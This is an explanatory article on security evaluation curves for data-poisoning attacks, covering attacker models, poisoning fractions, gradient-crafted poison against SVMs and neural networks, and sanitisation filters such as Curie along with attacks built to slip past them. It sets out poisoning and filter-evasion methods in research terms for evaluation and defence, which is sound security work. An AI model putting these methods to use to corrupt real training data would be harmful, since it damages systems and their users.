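# Security evaluation curves for poisoning attacks: how test error grows with the fraction of poisoned training points

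## Poisoning attacks and the curve that measures them

A poisoning attack manipulates a machine-learning model's training data to make the trained model misbehave. A security evaluation curve for poisoning plots the model's error on clean data against the fraction of the training data that is poisoned. The curve starts at the ordinary error rate, where no data is poisoned, and its slope shows how quickly the error grows as the fraction increases.

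A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. To build one, a developer collects examples labelled with the right answers (the training set) and runs a training procedure on them, which outputs a model. The *learner* is the training procedure together with its settings. The same learner can output a different model when the training set changes, and a poisoner exploits this. To measure how good a model is, the developer runs it on a test set of labelled examples that were not used in training. The test error is the share of these examples that the model gets wrong. It is called the clean test error if nobody has tampered with the test examples.

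### A spam filter that retrains on its users' mail

An operator might retrain a spam filter every week on users' reports. When a user marks a message as spam or moves one out of the spam folder, the message goes into the next training set with the user's label. This keeps the filter current as spam changes, but it also lets anyone with an account control part of the training set.

Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, described groups of spammers that reported huge amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam", hoping to shift the filter's boundary between good mail and bad. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

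An attacker can also make a filter mark legitimate mail as spam. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues did this to SpamBayes, an open-source filter, in the experiments reported in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. SpamBayes gives each word a raw score of *s*/(*s* + *h*), where *s* is the share of spam emails that contain the word and *h* is the share of legitimate emails that contain it. A word found only in spam therefore scores 1, and a word found only in legitimate mail scores 0. The filter then smooths these scores and combines those of the most informative words to classify the whole message as legitimate, spam or unsure.

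The attacker sends emails that each contain an entire English dictionary, 98,568 words in one version. Because these emails are junk, they enter the training set as spam, which raises the spam score of every word in them. In a hypothetical example, a word that occurs in 20 of 5,000 legitimate emails and 1 of 5,000 spam emails has a raw score of about 0.05. Adding 101 dictionary emails to the spam raises that score to about 0.83. The scores of common words change less, but legitimate emails contain many moderately rare words. With 101 attack emails added to 10,000 ordinary ones, about 1% of the training set, so much legitimate mail was classified as spam or unsure that Nelson and colleagues judged the filter useless to most people.

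### Describing the attacker

A learner is secure only against a particular attacker, so an evaluation must first specify the attacker. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) proposed a model of the attacker with four parts: goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. They assumed that the attacker is rational, so the first three parts determine the strategy.

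The goal is a quantity that the attacker tries to maximise. It depends on the kind of harm the attacker wants and on whether the attacker targets a few specific inputs or a broad set. An integrity violation lets malicious inputs past the classifier, an availability violation denies service to legitimate users, and a privacy violation leaks confidential information.

The attacker's knowledge can include the training data, the features (the measured properties of each input, such as which words it contains), the learning algorithm, the trained model's parameters, and any feedback the system gives its users. Biggio and colleagues advised designers not to overestimate how much of this they can keep secret.

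The attacker's capability describes whether they can alter the training data, the data the model processes in operation, or both. It also covers how many examples of each class they can control, whether they can change the balance between classes, and which features they can manipulate and by how much. The application can impose further limits. For example, a malicious program must still run after its author has disguised it.

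The strategy is then the best available plan for shifting the class balance, choosing what share of each class to manipulate, and setting the features. Finding that plan sometimes takes heavy optimisation, but the dictionary attack needs almost none. In this attack, the attacker wants legitimate mail in general to be misfiled, knows little beyond the victim's language, and can write email bodies but not headers. The attacker's emails are always labelled "spam". Nelson and colleagues argued that the optimal email under these conditions contains every possible word, because adding one word never changes another word's score and a higher word score never lowers a message's score. In practice, the attacker approximates this email with a dictionary.

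The amount of poison is only one entry in this description, under capability. A security evaluation curve varies that entry and holds the rest fixed, so the same learner has a different curve for each combination of goal, knowledge and remaining capability. According to the OECD's summary, the 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, still classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, along with the type of system and the stage of its life cycle.

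### Kinds of poisoning

The survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, divides poisoning by what the attacker wants to happen at test time.

- **Indiscriminate attacks** aim to raise the error on clean test data in general. The dictionary attack is one.
- **Targeted attacks** aim at chosen test inputs and leave the rest alone. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants a rival's bid to vanish, and who therefore sends the victim spam full of the rival's company, product and staff names. In their test, an attacker who could guess only 30% of the words in the target email still changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets.
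- **Backdoor attacks** plant a trigger. The attacker adds training examples that contain a specific pattern, all with a label of the attacker's choosing, and the model comes to associate the pattern with the label. Afterwards any input that carries the trigger gets that label. A stop sign with the right sticker on it becomes a speed-limit sign, while other stop signs remain stop signs.

Clean test error is the natural measure for indiscriminate attacks. Targeted and backdoor attacks can succeed while barely changing it, so for these researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted or triggered inputs on which the attacker gets the intended output.

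Names for these attacks vary across the literature. Cinà and colleagues also call indiscriminate attacks "availability" attacks, and NIST (2023) lists "availability poisoning" next to targeted and backdoor poisoning. The term "targeted" is more confusing because its meaning varies too. Some authors call an attack targeted when the attacker wants a specific wrong answer, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, whichever inputs are involved. Here the term refers to which inputs the attacker wants misclassified.

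Attacks also differ in how they change the training set, which later affects how we count poisoned points. An attacker may inject new points, as the sender of dictionary emails does, or alter existing ones. In a label-flip attack, the attacker changes only the labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes the inputs too slightly for a person to notice, and the labels stay correct, perhaps because human experts assign them. An attacker can also inject points with wrong labels, as a spammer does by sending junk and then reporting it as legitimate.

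In their survey, Cinà and colleagues sorted attacks by how much of the training set they need, calling up to 10% small and up to 30% medium. Indiscriminate clean-label attacks on deep neural networks tended to need far more than 30%. They consider this a very demanding assumption, since a developer who gathers data from the web or from many contributors rarely gets most of it from one hostile source.

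### Why ordinary testing does not measure security

A standard way to estimate how a model will perform is *k*-fold cross-validation. Developers split the collected data into *k* parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, repeat until each part has been the test set, and average the results. This uses every example for both training and testing without testing a model on its own training data.

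Testing a model on held-out data assumes stationarity, meaning that the data in operation will follow the same distribution as the data already collected. This may be nearly true for handwriting or crop diseases, but a poisoning attacker deliberately violates it. The attacker makes the training data differ from the data on which users will rely on the model, and chooses the size and direction of the difference. Resampling clean examples collected before the attack cannot show what effect this would have. If the collected data already contain poison, cross-validation is little better, because the held-out part also contains poison and the measured error no longer estimates clean test error.

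Biggio and colleagues concluded that a designer has to ask what-if questions by simulating an attack and measuring its effect. Their procedure still uses cross-validation (or another resampling method) to produce the training and test sets. It then replaces or supplements some of the training data with simulated attack samples, leaves the test set clean if the attack affects only training, and averages the results as usual. With no attack, the procedure reduces to ordinary performance evaluation.

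Such a simulation gives a result for only one amount of poison. The designer rarely knows how much poison to expect, but can repeat the simulation for a range of amounts.

### The curve

In *Wild Patterns*, a review of the field's first decade, Biggio and Roli (2017) define a security evaluation curve as a plot of how far a learning algorithm's performance drops as the strength of the attack increases. For attacks on a finished model, strength might be how much the attacker may distort an input image. For poisoning, it is the number of poisoned points in the training data. A robust learner's performance declines gradually, while a fragile learner's drops sharply after a small amount of poisoning.

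Their illustration plots the accuracy of two hypothetical classifiers, C1 and C2, against attack strength. With no attack, C2 is more accurate, so a designer who looked only at that end of the plot would choose it. As the attack gets stronger, C2 loses accuracy faster, and after the lines cross, C1 is more accurate. (If the plot showed test error instead, both lines would rise, with C2's starting lower and climbing more steeply.) The sketch contains no measurements, so it isn't evidence of how often real classifiers switch rank, but it shows why accuracy without an attack isn't enough to choose a classifier.

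Before the curve was defined, Nelson and colleagues had already plotted the percentage of legitimate mail that was misfiled against the percentage of the training set made up of attack messages, from 0.1% to 10%. In 2014 Biggio and colleagues, who cited that work as a precedent, drew similar curves for a detector of malicious network traffic, with poison making up from none to half of the training set. They stopped at half because they thought it unrealistic for an attacker to control the majority.

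A security evaluation curve describes one learner under one attack, so referring to a learner's curve without naming the attack is imprecise. In one example, Biggio and Roli trained a simple classifier on 200 images of the handwritten digits 0, 4 and 9 and drew two curves for it. One is for poisoning points crafted by an optimisation procedure, and the other is a baseline for randomly injected points with wrong labels.

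### Two ways to state the amount of poison

The horizontal axis looks like the easy part, and it is a regular source of confusion. Let *n* be the number of clean training points and *p* the number of poisoned ones. The poisoning fraction is the poisoned share of everything that the learner trains on:

ε = *p*/(*n* + *p*)

One can also state the amount of poisoning relative to the clean data alone, as the ratio *r* = *p*/*n*. Papers tend to report either measure as a percentage without saying which it is. In their network experiment, Biggio and colleagues began with 20,000 clean packets and added attack packets until the set held 40,000, so the poisoning was 50% by ε and 100% by *r*. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the first formula by *n* gives ε = *r*/(1 + *r*), and solving for *r* gives *r* = ε/(1 − ε).

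| Poisoned points per 100 clean ones (*r*, in %) | Share of the whole training set (ε, in %) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 16.7 |
| 50 | 33.3 |
| 100 | 50 |

The difference between *r* and ε hardly matters at a few percent. At 20% and above, it can make one learner look more robust than another only because its testers used the other axis. For example, when a learner is tested at *r* = 50%, poisoned points make up 33% of its training set (ε = 33%).

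Even careful papers sometimes misreport the poisoning fraction, so it is worth recalculating the fraction when a paper gives raw counts. For one of their targeted experiments, Nelson and colleagues reported 300 attack emails as 16% "of the original number of training emails", which describes *r*. But the inbox held 5,000 emails, so *r* is 6% and ε is 5.7%.

Both measures count points and ignore their size. In the dictionary attack, 204 emails made up 2% of the messages, but in one variant they contained about seven times as many words as the entire original collection. If the axis counted words instead of messages, the same attack would look much larger.

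When the attacker alters existing points, the training set keeps its size. If the attacker alters *m* of *N* points, ε is *m*/*N*. The formula *p*/(*n* + *p*) still holds if *n* is the number of points that remain clean, *N* − *m*, rather than the number the developer started with. Starting from 20,000 clean points, an attacker reaches ε = 10% by altering 2,000 points or adding 2,222, and ε = 50% by altering 10,000 or adding 20,000. Alteration also destroys good data. At ε = 10%, the learner has lost 2,000 clean examples, and part of any rise in error may come from that loss. Two curves with the same ε on the axis can therefore describe rather different situations.

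The meaning of "10% of the original training set" also depends on the type of attack. A label-flip attack doesn't change the size of the set, so the figure is ε. An injection attack adds points, so the figure is *r*, and ε is 9.1%.

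## How a curve is produced

For each point on a security evaluation curve, a tester simulates the attack at one poisoning fraction, retrains the learner, and averages its error on clean test data over several splits of the data. Crafting the poisoning points is the hard part, and poorly crafted ones can make a fragile learner look robust.

### Setting up the experiment

The tester first fixes everything about the attacker except the amount of poison. Testers often assume the attacker knows everything about the system. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) call this a perfect-knowledge attack in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*. They concede that it may not match practical cases, but use it to study the most damage an attacker could do.

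The tester then splits the data, using three separate sets if the attack tunes its poison. The learner trains on the training set, to which the attacker adds the poison. The attacker uses a clean validation set to check how much damage a candidate poison does. The tester keeps a test set that neither of them uses, only for the final measurement. Without it, the tester would report the error on the examples that the attacker tuned the poison against, which Muñoz-González and colleagues note is a biased estimate of the true error. In one of their experiments, on handwritten digits, they used 1,000 images for training, 1,000 for validation and 8,000 for testing.

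Random splits aren't always appropriate. For their 2014 test of a network-traffic detector, Biggio and colleagues kept the packets in chronological order, with legitimate traffic from one day for training and from the next day for testing. They also let the simulated attacker see part of the test set. The attacker knew which intrusions they would attempt later and gave the poison the same feature values as those intrusions in the test data, so that the detector would learn them as normal traffic.

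Finally, the tester chooses a grid of poisoning fractions. It should include zero, because the rise in error is hard to interpret without the starting value. The upper end depends on how much data an attacker could plausibly control. Muñoz-González and colleagues added up to 60 poisoned images to the 1,000 clean ones (ε = 5.7%), and up to 20 poisoned examples to training sets of 100 in their spam and malware tests (ε = 16.7%). With 100 clean points, each poisoned point raises ε by up to one percentage point, so the grid can't be much finer than that.

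### Sampling an attacked training set

The 2014 framework by Biggio and colleagues includes a general algorithm for building the poisoned training set. It assumes two classes, legitimate (L) and malicious (M), and a yes/no variable *A* that records whether an example comes from the attacker. To build a set of a chosen size, the tester repeats these steps until the set is full:

1. Draw a class *y* from *p*(*Y*), the class proportions under attack.
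2. Draw *a*, the value of *A*, from *p*(*A* | *Y* = *y*), which gives the attacker's share of that class.
3. Draw the features *x* from the distribution for that combination of *y* and *a*. If there is no formula for this distribution, pick an example at random, with replacement, from a stored collection of that kind.
4. Add (*x*, *y*) to the training set.

The stored collection of clean examples is the original training data of that class. The tester can fill the collection of attack examples using any simulation method, so the same algorithm works for many attacks.

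In the network experiment, every malicious training example came from the attacker and no legitimate one did, so ε equaled *p*(M). The detector treated all its training traffic as normal, so it never saw M, which only recorded a packet's origin. The attack examples were drawn from a collection of only 205 intrusions, so the 20,000 or so in the training set at ε = 50% included roughly 98 copies of each intrusion.

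Because the algorithm draws classes at random, it fixes the expected number of poisoned points but not the actual number. This is harmless in a set of 40,000 points, but in a set of 100 with ε = 5%, the number of poisoned points has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so one run could easily contain three and another seven. It is better to fix the count in small experiments.

The algorithm must also change when the attacker designs the attack examples based on the rest of the training set. In that case, Biggio and colleagues first draw all the pairs (*y*, *a*), then draw the features of the clean examples, and then construct the attack examples one at a time.

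### The attacker's optimisation problem

The sampling algorithm leaves open where good poison comes from. A common answer is to treat the attack as an optimisation problem. Let *D* be the clean training data, *P* the poison, *V* the attacker's validation set and *w* the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The attacker solves:

maximise *L*(*V*, ŵ) over all permitted *P*,

where ŵ is the *w* that minimises ℒ(*D* ∪ *P*, *w*).

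The second line is ordinary training, which finds the parameters ŵ with the lowest training loss ℒ, a measure of how badly the model fits the data, fitting the poison like any other data. The first line is the attacker's search for the poison *P* that leaves the trained model with the highest loss *L* on clean validation data. The attacker can influence ŵ only through *P*. This is a bilevel problem, because one optimisation sits inside the other.

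The attacker maximises a loss instead of the error rate because the error rate changes in jumps. Moving a poisoned point slightly usually doesn't change how any validation example is classified, so the attacker can't tell from the error rate which direction is better. A loss changes smoothly, or nearly so, and tends to rise and fall with the error rate.

The problem is hard because evaluating even one candidate *P* means training a model, and the attacker has many numbers to choose, 47,040 for 60 poisoned images of 784 pixels each. The attacker's objective also usually has many local peaks, even when the training problem has a single lowest point. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) note in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* that such problems are strongly NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that solves them all. In practice, testers look for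 a good local peak, so a measured curve shows the damage from the poison they found, which may not be the worst possible.

### Following the gradient

The attacker usually searches for a poisoning point by gradient ascent. They copy a training point, flip its label and keep the new label fixed. They retrain the model with this point, work out which small change to its features would raise the validation loss fastest, and make that change. If the point leaves the permitted range, they move it back. They keep retraining and adjusting the point until the loss stops rising noticeably.

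The hard step is working out the direction. The poisoned point *x* affects the validation loss through the trained parameters, so by the chain rule:

∂*L*/∂*x* = (∂*L*/∂ŵ) · (∂ŵ/∂*x*)

The first factor is easy to compute. The second describes how the result of an entire training run responds to a small change in one training point. Early attacks computed it by implicit differentiation. At the minimum of the training loss, the slope of ℒ with respect to *w* is zero. After *x* moves slightly and the model retrains, the slope must be zero again, so the parameters must have shifted by exactly enough to cancel the effect of the move. This gives:

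∂ŵ/∂*x* = −*H*⁻¹ · ∂²ℒ/∂*w*∂*x*, where *H* = ∂²ℒ/∂*w*²

A learner that only estimates an average provides a simple check. It chooses the *w* that minimises the sum of (*w* − *xᵢ*)² over 99 clean numbers and one poisoned number. Here *H* is 200 and the mixed derivative is −2, so ∂ŵ/∂*x* is 0.01. This matches direct calculation, since moving the poisoned number by 1 moves the average of all 100 numbers by 0.01.

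For a model with *d* parameters, *H* is a *d* × *d* matrix. Inverting it takes time proportional to *d*³ and memory proportional to *d*², which is impractical for a large neural network. Solving a system of linear equations step by step avoids the inversion, but the formula still assumes that training has reached its minimum almost exactly, which rarely happens with neural networks.

Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided this problem with back-gradient optimisation. They treated training as a fixed number of small parameter updates and worked backwards from the last update to the first, adding up the poisoned point's influence on each. Storing the parameters from every update would take too much memory, so their method recovers them by running the updates in reverse. Depending on the learner, their experiments needed between 60 and 200 updates. The method let them craft poison directly against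 neural networks, whereas earlier attackers would have needed a simpler model as a stand-in.

### Cheaper ways to make poison

A label-flip attacker has a smaller problem, choosing only which points to mislabel, but finding the best set of flips is still NP-hard. According to Cinà and colleagues, random flips can be far from the best, so researchers have proposed heuristics that approximate the best set. Their survey also describes a heuristic that attacks linear classifiers faster by reducing the number of variables, and generative models that, once trained, produce poisoned examples in bulk.

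A tester can also craft the poison against a surrogate, a learner that stands in for the real one, and then use it on the real learner. The damage it does there depends on both learners. Muñoz-González and colleagues tried this with two linear learners (logistic regression and Adaline) and a small neural network, on spam and malware data. Poison made for one linear learner did about as much damage to the other. It did less damage to the neural network, but the effect was still noticeable. Poison made for the neural network did much less damage to the linear learners.

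Reusing poisoned points made for one learner against another saves work but can flatten the second learner's curve. On the spam data, when the attacker controlled 15% of the training set and made poison for each learner, the error rose to as much as 30% for the linear learners and 25% for the network. If a tester had made poison only for logistic regression and used it on all three learners, the network would have looked more robust than it did under the attack made for it.

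### One crafted point against a support vector machine

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) presents the classic gradient attack. A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a flat boundary, placed to leave a wide margin between the boundary and the examples on either side. It tolerates some examples inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, with a penalty scaled by a constant *C*. After training, only these examples and those on the edge of the margin affect where the boundary lies.

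This property makes the gradient manageable because, as long as no example changes its role, a small move of the poisoned point shifts the boundary smoothly, and an exact formula gives the shift. Biggio and colleagues therefore took many tiny steps and updated the SVM after each one. The starting point matters because if the poisoned point drifts outside the margin on the side that matches its label, it no longer affects the boundary and the search stalls.

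The experiments tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The SVM distinguished 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. Each pair used 100 training images and 500 validation images, drawn at random, with *C* set to 1. The final measurement used MNIST's own test images of the two digits. The attacker knew the training data.

In the runs shown, one for each pair of digits, adding a single crafted image to 100 training images raised the test error from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. This is a poisoning fraction of just under 1%. The attack made the images look more like the digit named on their label. In the first task, for example, it started from a 7 labelled as a 1 and straightened the bottom of the 7 until it looked more like a 1.

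### Random label flips as a baseline

Some of this damage might come from the wrong label rather than from crafting the image. Biggio and colleagues could check this in the same runs, because each attack began with an ordinary training image whose label they had flipped. The error at the first step measures the effect of the flip alone, and the error at the end was much higher. But this comparison uses only one flipped image per task, and a different image might have done more or less damage.

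Muñoz-González and colleagues drew two curves in their experiment with all ten digits, one for crafted points and one for validation images that they had added to the training set with random labels. The crafted points almost doubled the classification error at less than 6% poisoning, while the randomly labelled images increased it much less.

Random label flips are a useful baseline because they take very little computation and resemble the mistakes of careless labellers. If a crafted attack does no better than random flips, the tester should suspect a flaw in the attack's search before concluding that the learner is robust. The search may have used steps that were too small or started from a bad point.

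### Averaging the runs and showing the spread

Biggio and colleagues also produced a curve for several poisoned points by injecting more crafted images into the same class and averaging the error over several random draws of the training and validation sets. The error grew steadily with the percentage of poisoned points. The variance between runs was quite high, which they attributed to the small training and validation sets. With only 100 training images, each draw produces a somewhat different SVM boundary, with different weak spots for the attacker to exploit.

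Test error varies from run to run, so a curve needs repeated runs and some display of how much they differ. Muñoz-González and colleagues averaged over ten random splits. Testers usually draw the mean as a line with a shaded band around it, and they should say what the band represents. The standard deviation measures how much individual runs differ, which matters to a developer who will train on one dataset and wants to know how high the error could be. The standard error measures how precisely the runs estimate the mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so with ten runs its band is less than a third as wide, and the same results look less noisy.

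Even the standard error can be too small. In the malware experiment, every split came from the same 1,079 programs and used 500 of them for training and validation. Any two runs therefore shared many programs, so their results would tend to agree more closely than results from freshly collected data.

### Choices that change the curve

Two testers can follow this procedure with the same learner, data and gradient method and still get different curves, partly because they may optimise multiple poisoned points in different ways. A point that does the most damage alone isn't necessarily the best member of a group, since its effect may largely duplicate that of another point. In 2012 Biggio and colleagues crafted the points one after another, and suggested that moving them all at once might work better. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe a compromise in which the attacker goes through the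 set several times, improving each point while holding the others fixed. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues optimise the whole batch together, which also reduces computation.

If the tester crafts poisoning points in sequence, the set used at 4% is contained in the set used at 5%. The tester can then get a whole curve from one long attack by measuring the error after each addition. Crafting a new set at each fraction takes more work but lets the tester choose all the points to suit that fraction. It also adds noise because each search may end at a different local maximum, so a dip in the error as ε increases may be the result of one poor search. Nested sets avoid that kind of noise, but a badly placed early point remains in every later set.

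The limits on feature values can matter even more. In the average example, moving a poisoned number by 100 shifts the estimate by 1, and moving it by 10,000 shifts the estimate by 100. A linear SVM has a similar weakness. Biggio and colleagues found that its validation loss could grow without limit as the poisoned point moved away, so they stopped the search when the point got too far from the training data. In a two-dimensional demonstration, they confined the point to a square, and it ended up in a corner. The height of such a curve therefore depends partly on how far the tester allows poisoned points to move.

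Pixel values have a natural range, but many other features have none or allow only certain values. The spam data that Muñoz-González and colleagues used record only whether each of 54 words is present, but a gradient step produces fractions. Even if the feature values are valid, the attacker must write an email that has them. Biggio and colleagues left this problem unsolved in 2012. They also pointed out that their attacker chooses the labels of the poisoned points, which is impossible when a trusted person assigns them. A curve that ignores such restrictions may show the effect of poisoned points that no attacker could add to the training data.

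The tester must also decide whether the learner's settings stay fixed as the poison increases. Many learners have a regularisation strength λ, which penalises large parameters and keeps the model from reacting too strongly to individual examples. A developer would normally tune λ to the data, yet most earlier attacks held it constant at every poisoning fraction. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead let the defender choose λ to minimise the loss on a small trusted dataset while the attacker chose the poison to maximise the same loss:

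minimise over λ, maximise over *P*: *L*(*V*, ŵ),

where ŵ is the *w* that minimises ℒ(*D* ∪ *P*, λ, *w*).

They ran this attack on logistic regression and deep neural networks, using several image datasets. The chosen λ rose with the number of poisoned points, which partly offset the attack. They concluded that curves with a fixed λ are too pessimistic. A low fixed value makes the learner brittle under attack, and a high one makes it less accurate even on clean data.

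This benefit depends on having clean data to tune on. A developer who tunes λ by cross-validation on the collected data would be using poisoned examples to judge each setting. A learner with a fixed λ and one that retunes λ on trusted data can rank differently against a third learner, so a published curve should state whether the tester retuned the settings, and on which data.

### What software automates

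Tools for this work first covered attacks on already trained models. *AdversariaLib* (2016), which its developers described as the first open-source library for this kind of security evaluation, implemented one such attack, and they left poisoning for later. *secml* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) is a Python library that includes poisoning attacks and built-in functions for security evaluation curves. Its documentation lists poisoning attacks on SVMs, logistic regression and ridge models.

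The secml library automates the central loop. The user supplies an attack, the name of the parameter that sets its strength, and a list of values. The library repeats the evaluation at each value, adding zero if the list doesn't start with it. Its plotting code can draw the mean with a band of one standard deviation either side, and by default it labels the horizontal axis with the parameter's name. For a poisoning attack, that parameter may well be the number of poisoned points, which the user then has to convert to ε.

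The library's tutorial, *Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning models*, tests only one amount of poison. It trains an SVM with a curved boundary on 100 artificial points, adds 20 crafted ones (ε = 16.7%) and reports that accuracy on 100 test points falls from 94% to 88%. The error doubles, but the difference is only six test points in a single run. The tutorial keeps the crafted points' feature values between the lowest and highest in the validation set, though the user can remove that limit.

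The tutorial's code also splits the data incorrectly. It sets aside 100 of the 300 points for testing, then draws the training and validation sets from all 300 points instead of the remaining 200. Test points can therefore end up in the other two sets, so the reported 88% may not be measured only on unseen data. A tester who adapts this code should correct the second split before running the attack.

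The usage example for SecML-Torch, a related library for PyTorch models, shows an attack on an already trained classifier. To draw a poisoning curve with a tool like this, a tester would have to add a loop that retrains the model at each poisoning fraction. Even with secml, the tester has to decide what the attacker knows, which feature values are realistic and whether to retune the learner.

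## What a measured curve can and cannot bound

A measured security evaluation curve shows the test error under the attack the tester ran. The *worst-case curve* shows the highest clean test error that any permitted attack could cause at each poisoning fraction. Apart from measurement noise, the measured curve lies on or below the worst-case curve. A measured curve can therefore show that a learner is fragile, but not that it is robust. Showing robustness requires proving an upper bound on test error that holds for every permitted attack, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

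### Why a measured curve is a floor

Suppose a tester has fixed the learner, the clean data and the set of attacks that the attacker's capability permits. Two premises are enough:

1. The worst-case error at a given ε is the highest error that any attack in this set causes.
2. The attack that the tester ran is in the set.

The worst-case error is at least as high as the measured error, even if the attack is weak. Random label flips, for example, give a valid lower bound, though usually a loose one.

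Trying more attacks never lowers the lower bound on the worst-case error. If three attacks at ε = 5% cause errors of 8%, 12% and 20%, the worst-case error is at least 20%. A lower bound for one amount of poison also holds for larger amounts, because the attacker doesn't have to use the whole budget. If 30 points caused an error of 18% and 50 points caused only 16%, the worst-case error for a budget of up to 50 points is still at least 18%.

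The second premise fails if the tester's attack breaks the real attacker's limits on features or labels, because the curve may then lie above the true worst case. The floor also applies only to the exact learner tested, so a curve measured at a fixed regularisation strength gives no floor for a learner that retunes that strength. A measured error can also exceed the true value by chance, so the floor is subject to the uncertainty shown by the band around the curve.

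A measured curve can show a designer that a system fails a security requirement, but not that it meets one. Suppose the test error must stay below 10% at ε = 3%. If one attack reliably causes 12% error, the system fails the requirement. If the attack causes only 4%, the system might still fail, because a better attack might cause 12%.

### A flat curve for a filter called Curie

Many defences filter the training data before training the classifier. The learner is then the filter and classifier together, and a good filter should flatten its curve. Laishram and Phoha (2016) proposed such a filter for SVMs, *Curie*. They designed it to counter attacks like the 2012 gradient attack by Biggio and colleagues, which produces poisoned points that look much like ordinary data but have the wrong label.

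Curie first groups the training points into clusters by their features, ignoring the labels. It then adds the label to each point as an extra feature, multiplied by a large weight ω, and computes the point's average squared distance from other points in its cluster. With the two classes coded as 0 and 1, this score is:

score = (average squared distance in the original features) + ω² × (share of those points with the other label)

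A mislabelled 0 among correctly labelled 0s scores near ω² or above, while its neighbours score much lower. Curie discards points that score unusually high compared with the rest of the training set.

Laishram and Phoha tested the filter on 2,500 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, to which they added up to 125 poisoned points (ε = 4.8%). Without the filter, the accuracy of a linear SVM fell from 99.2% to 93.4% with 75 poisoned points and to 85.1% with 125. With the filter, it stayed between 98.9% and 99.1%.

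The flat curve shows that Curie removes the poison made by this attack. Laishram and Phoha assumed that the attacker knew everything about the classifier, but the attack they ran was designed for an SVM without a filter. They acknowledged that an attacker facing Curie would need points that pass the filter and still damage the SVM, and wrote that they knew of no attack that produced such points. They measured accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation without stating whether the held-out folds were free of poison, so their figures may not be clean test accuracy.

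An attacker might be able to evade the filter by placing many poisoned points with the same label close together, away from the clean data. If they formed their own cluster, all its labels would agree, so the second term of the score would be zero. Such points might do little harm to a classifier that separates 0s from 1s. Laishram and Phoha didn't test this attack, so the flat curve doesn't show whether it would work.

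### Attacks that anticipate the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, built attacks that take filtering into account from the start. They tested five filters, each of which discarded the most anomalous 5% of each class:

- The L2 filter removes points far from the average of their class.
- The slab filter also measures distance from the class average, but only along the line that joins the two averages.
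- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and removes the points that it fits worst.
- The SVD filter finds the main directions in which the data vary and removes points that lie far outside them.
- The nearest-neighbour filter removes points that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

Koh and colleagues didn't test Curie, so their experiments don't show that anyone has broken it. The five filters they did test stopped every existing attack they tried, but failed against the new attacks on several datasets. Stopping attacks that don't take a defence into account is therefore weak evidence that the defence is secure.

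The new attacks rely on two ideas, one of which is to concentrate the poison in a few places. A poisoned point with several others beside it is close to its neighbours, and a model is more likely to fit a group of points than a lone one. Concentrating the poison need not weaken the attack. For a two-class SVM or logistic regression, Koh and colleagues proved that copies of two distinct points, one per class, can produce any model that a more varied set of the same size could produce. The proof assumes that the filter's limits stay fixed and that if the filter accepts two points of a class, it also accepts any point between them.

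Concentrating the poisoned points doesn't get them past the L2 and slab filters, because a little poison hardly moves a class average. Against these filters, the attacker treats the filter as a constraint and searches only among the points it will accept for those that do the most damage.

This search is the bilevel problem from the previous section with extra restrictions. Koh and colleagues' *influence attack* runs gradient ascent on it, which is slow. Their other two attacks first choose a bad model, called a decoy, and then look for poison that leads training to it. To find a decoy, they take test examples that the clean model already fits poorly, flip their labels, and train on the clean data plus copies of the flipped examples. The resulting model makes many test errors but still fits the clean training data fairly well, so a small amount of poison may be enough to move the learner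 towards it.

Once the decoy is fixed, the *KKT attack* can solve for the poison directly. At the end of training, the slopes of the loss from all the training points and the regularisation must cancel out. The clean data's contribution at the decoy is known, so the poison must supply the opposite. The *min-max attack* instead repeatedly adds the acceptable point that the current model fits worst, among those the decoy fits well. On the Enron spam data, the influence attack took 286 minutes to reach 17% error, while the KKT attack took 27 seconds.

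In the main experiments, Koh and colleagues designed each attack to evade all the filters at once, ran it against each filter separately, and judged it by its result against the most effective filter. They attacked linear SVMs, adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data (ε = 2.9%).

| Dataset | Task | Clean test error | Test error with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Spam or legitimate email | 2.9% | 23.7% |
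| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 11.9% | 29% |
| MNIST | Ten handwritten digits | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| Dogfish | Photograph of a dog or a fish | 1.3% | about 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Handwritten 1 or 7 | 0.7% | almost unchanged |

The MNIST figure is the error against the loss filter, and the error against the L2 filter was 15.2%. The Dogfish and MNIST-1-7 results come from the influence attack alone, so faster or better attacks might have done more damage. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text datasets are easier to attack because they have many more features and their classes are harder to separate with a flat boundary, but they leave the question open.

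The Enron results also show how much the floor depends on the attack. A label-flip attack with the same 3% of poison raised the error by only about two percentage points, even though it faced only the L2 filter. Gradient ascent without concentration reached at most 11% error against the loss and SVD filters, and the min-max attack without its decoy reached 10% against the loss filter. The full attacks reached 18.3% (influence), 22.5% (KKT) and 23.7% (min-max). A tester who tried only label flipping would therefore have drawn a nearly flat curve for a learner that is vulnerable to stronger attacks.

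### What a perfect-knowledge attack bounds

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli write that perfect-knowledge attacks provide "empirical upper bounds" on the loss of performance under attack. This is consistent with the claim that every measured curve is a lower bound, because the two statements compare different things.

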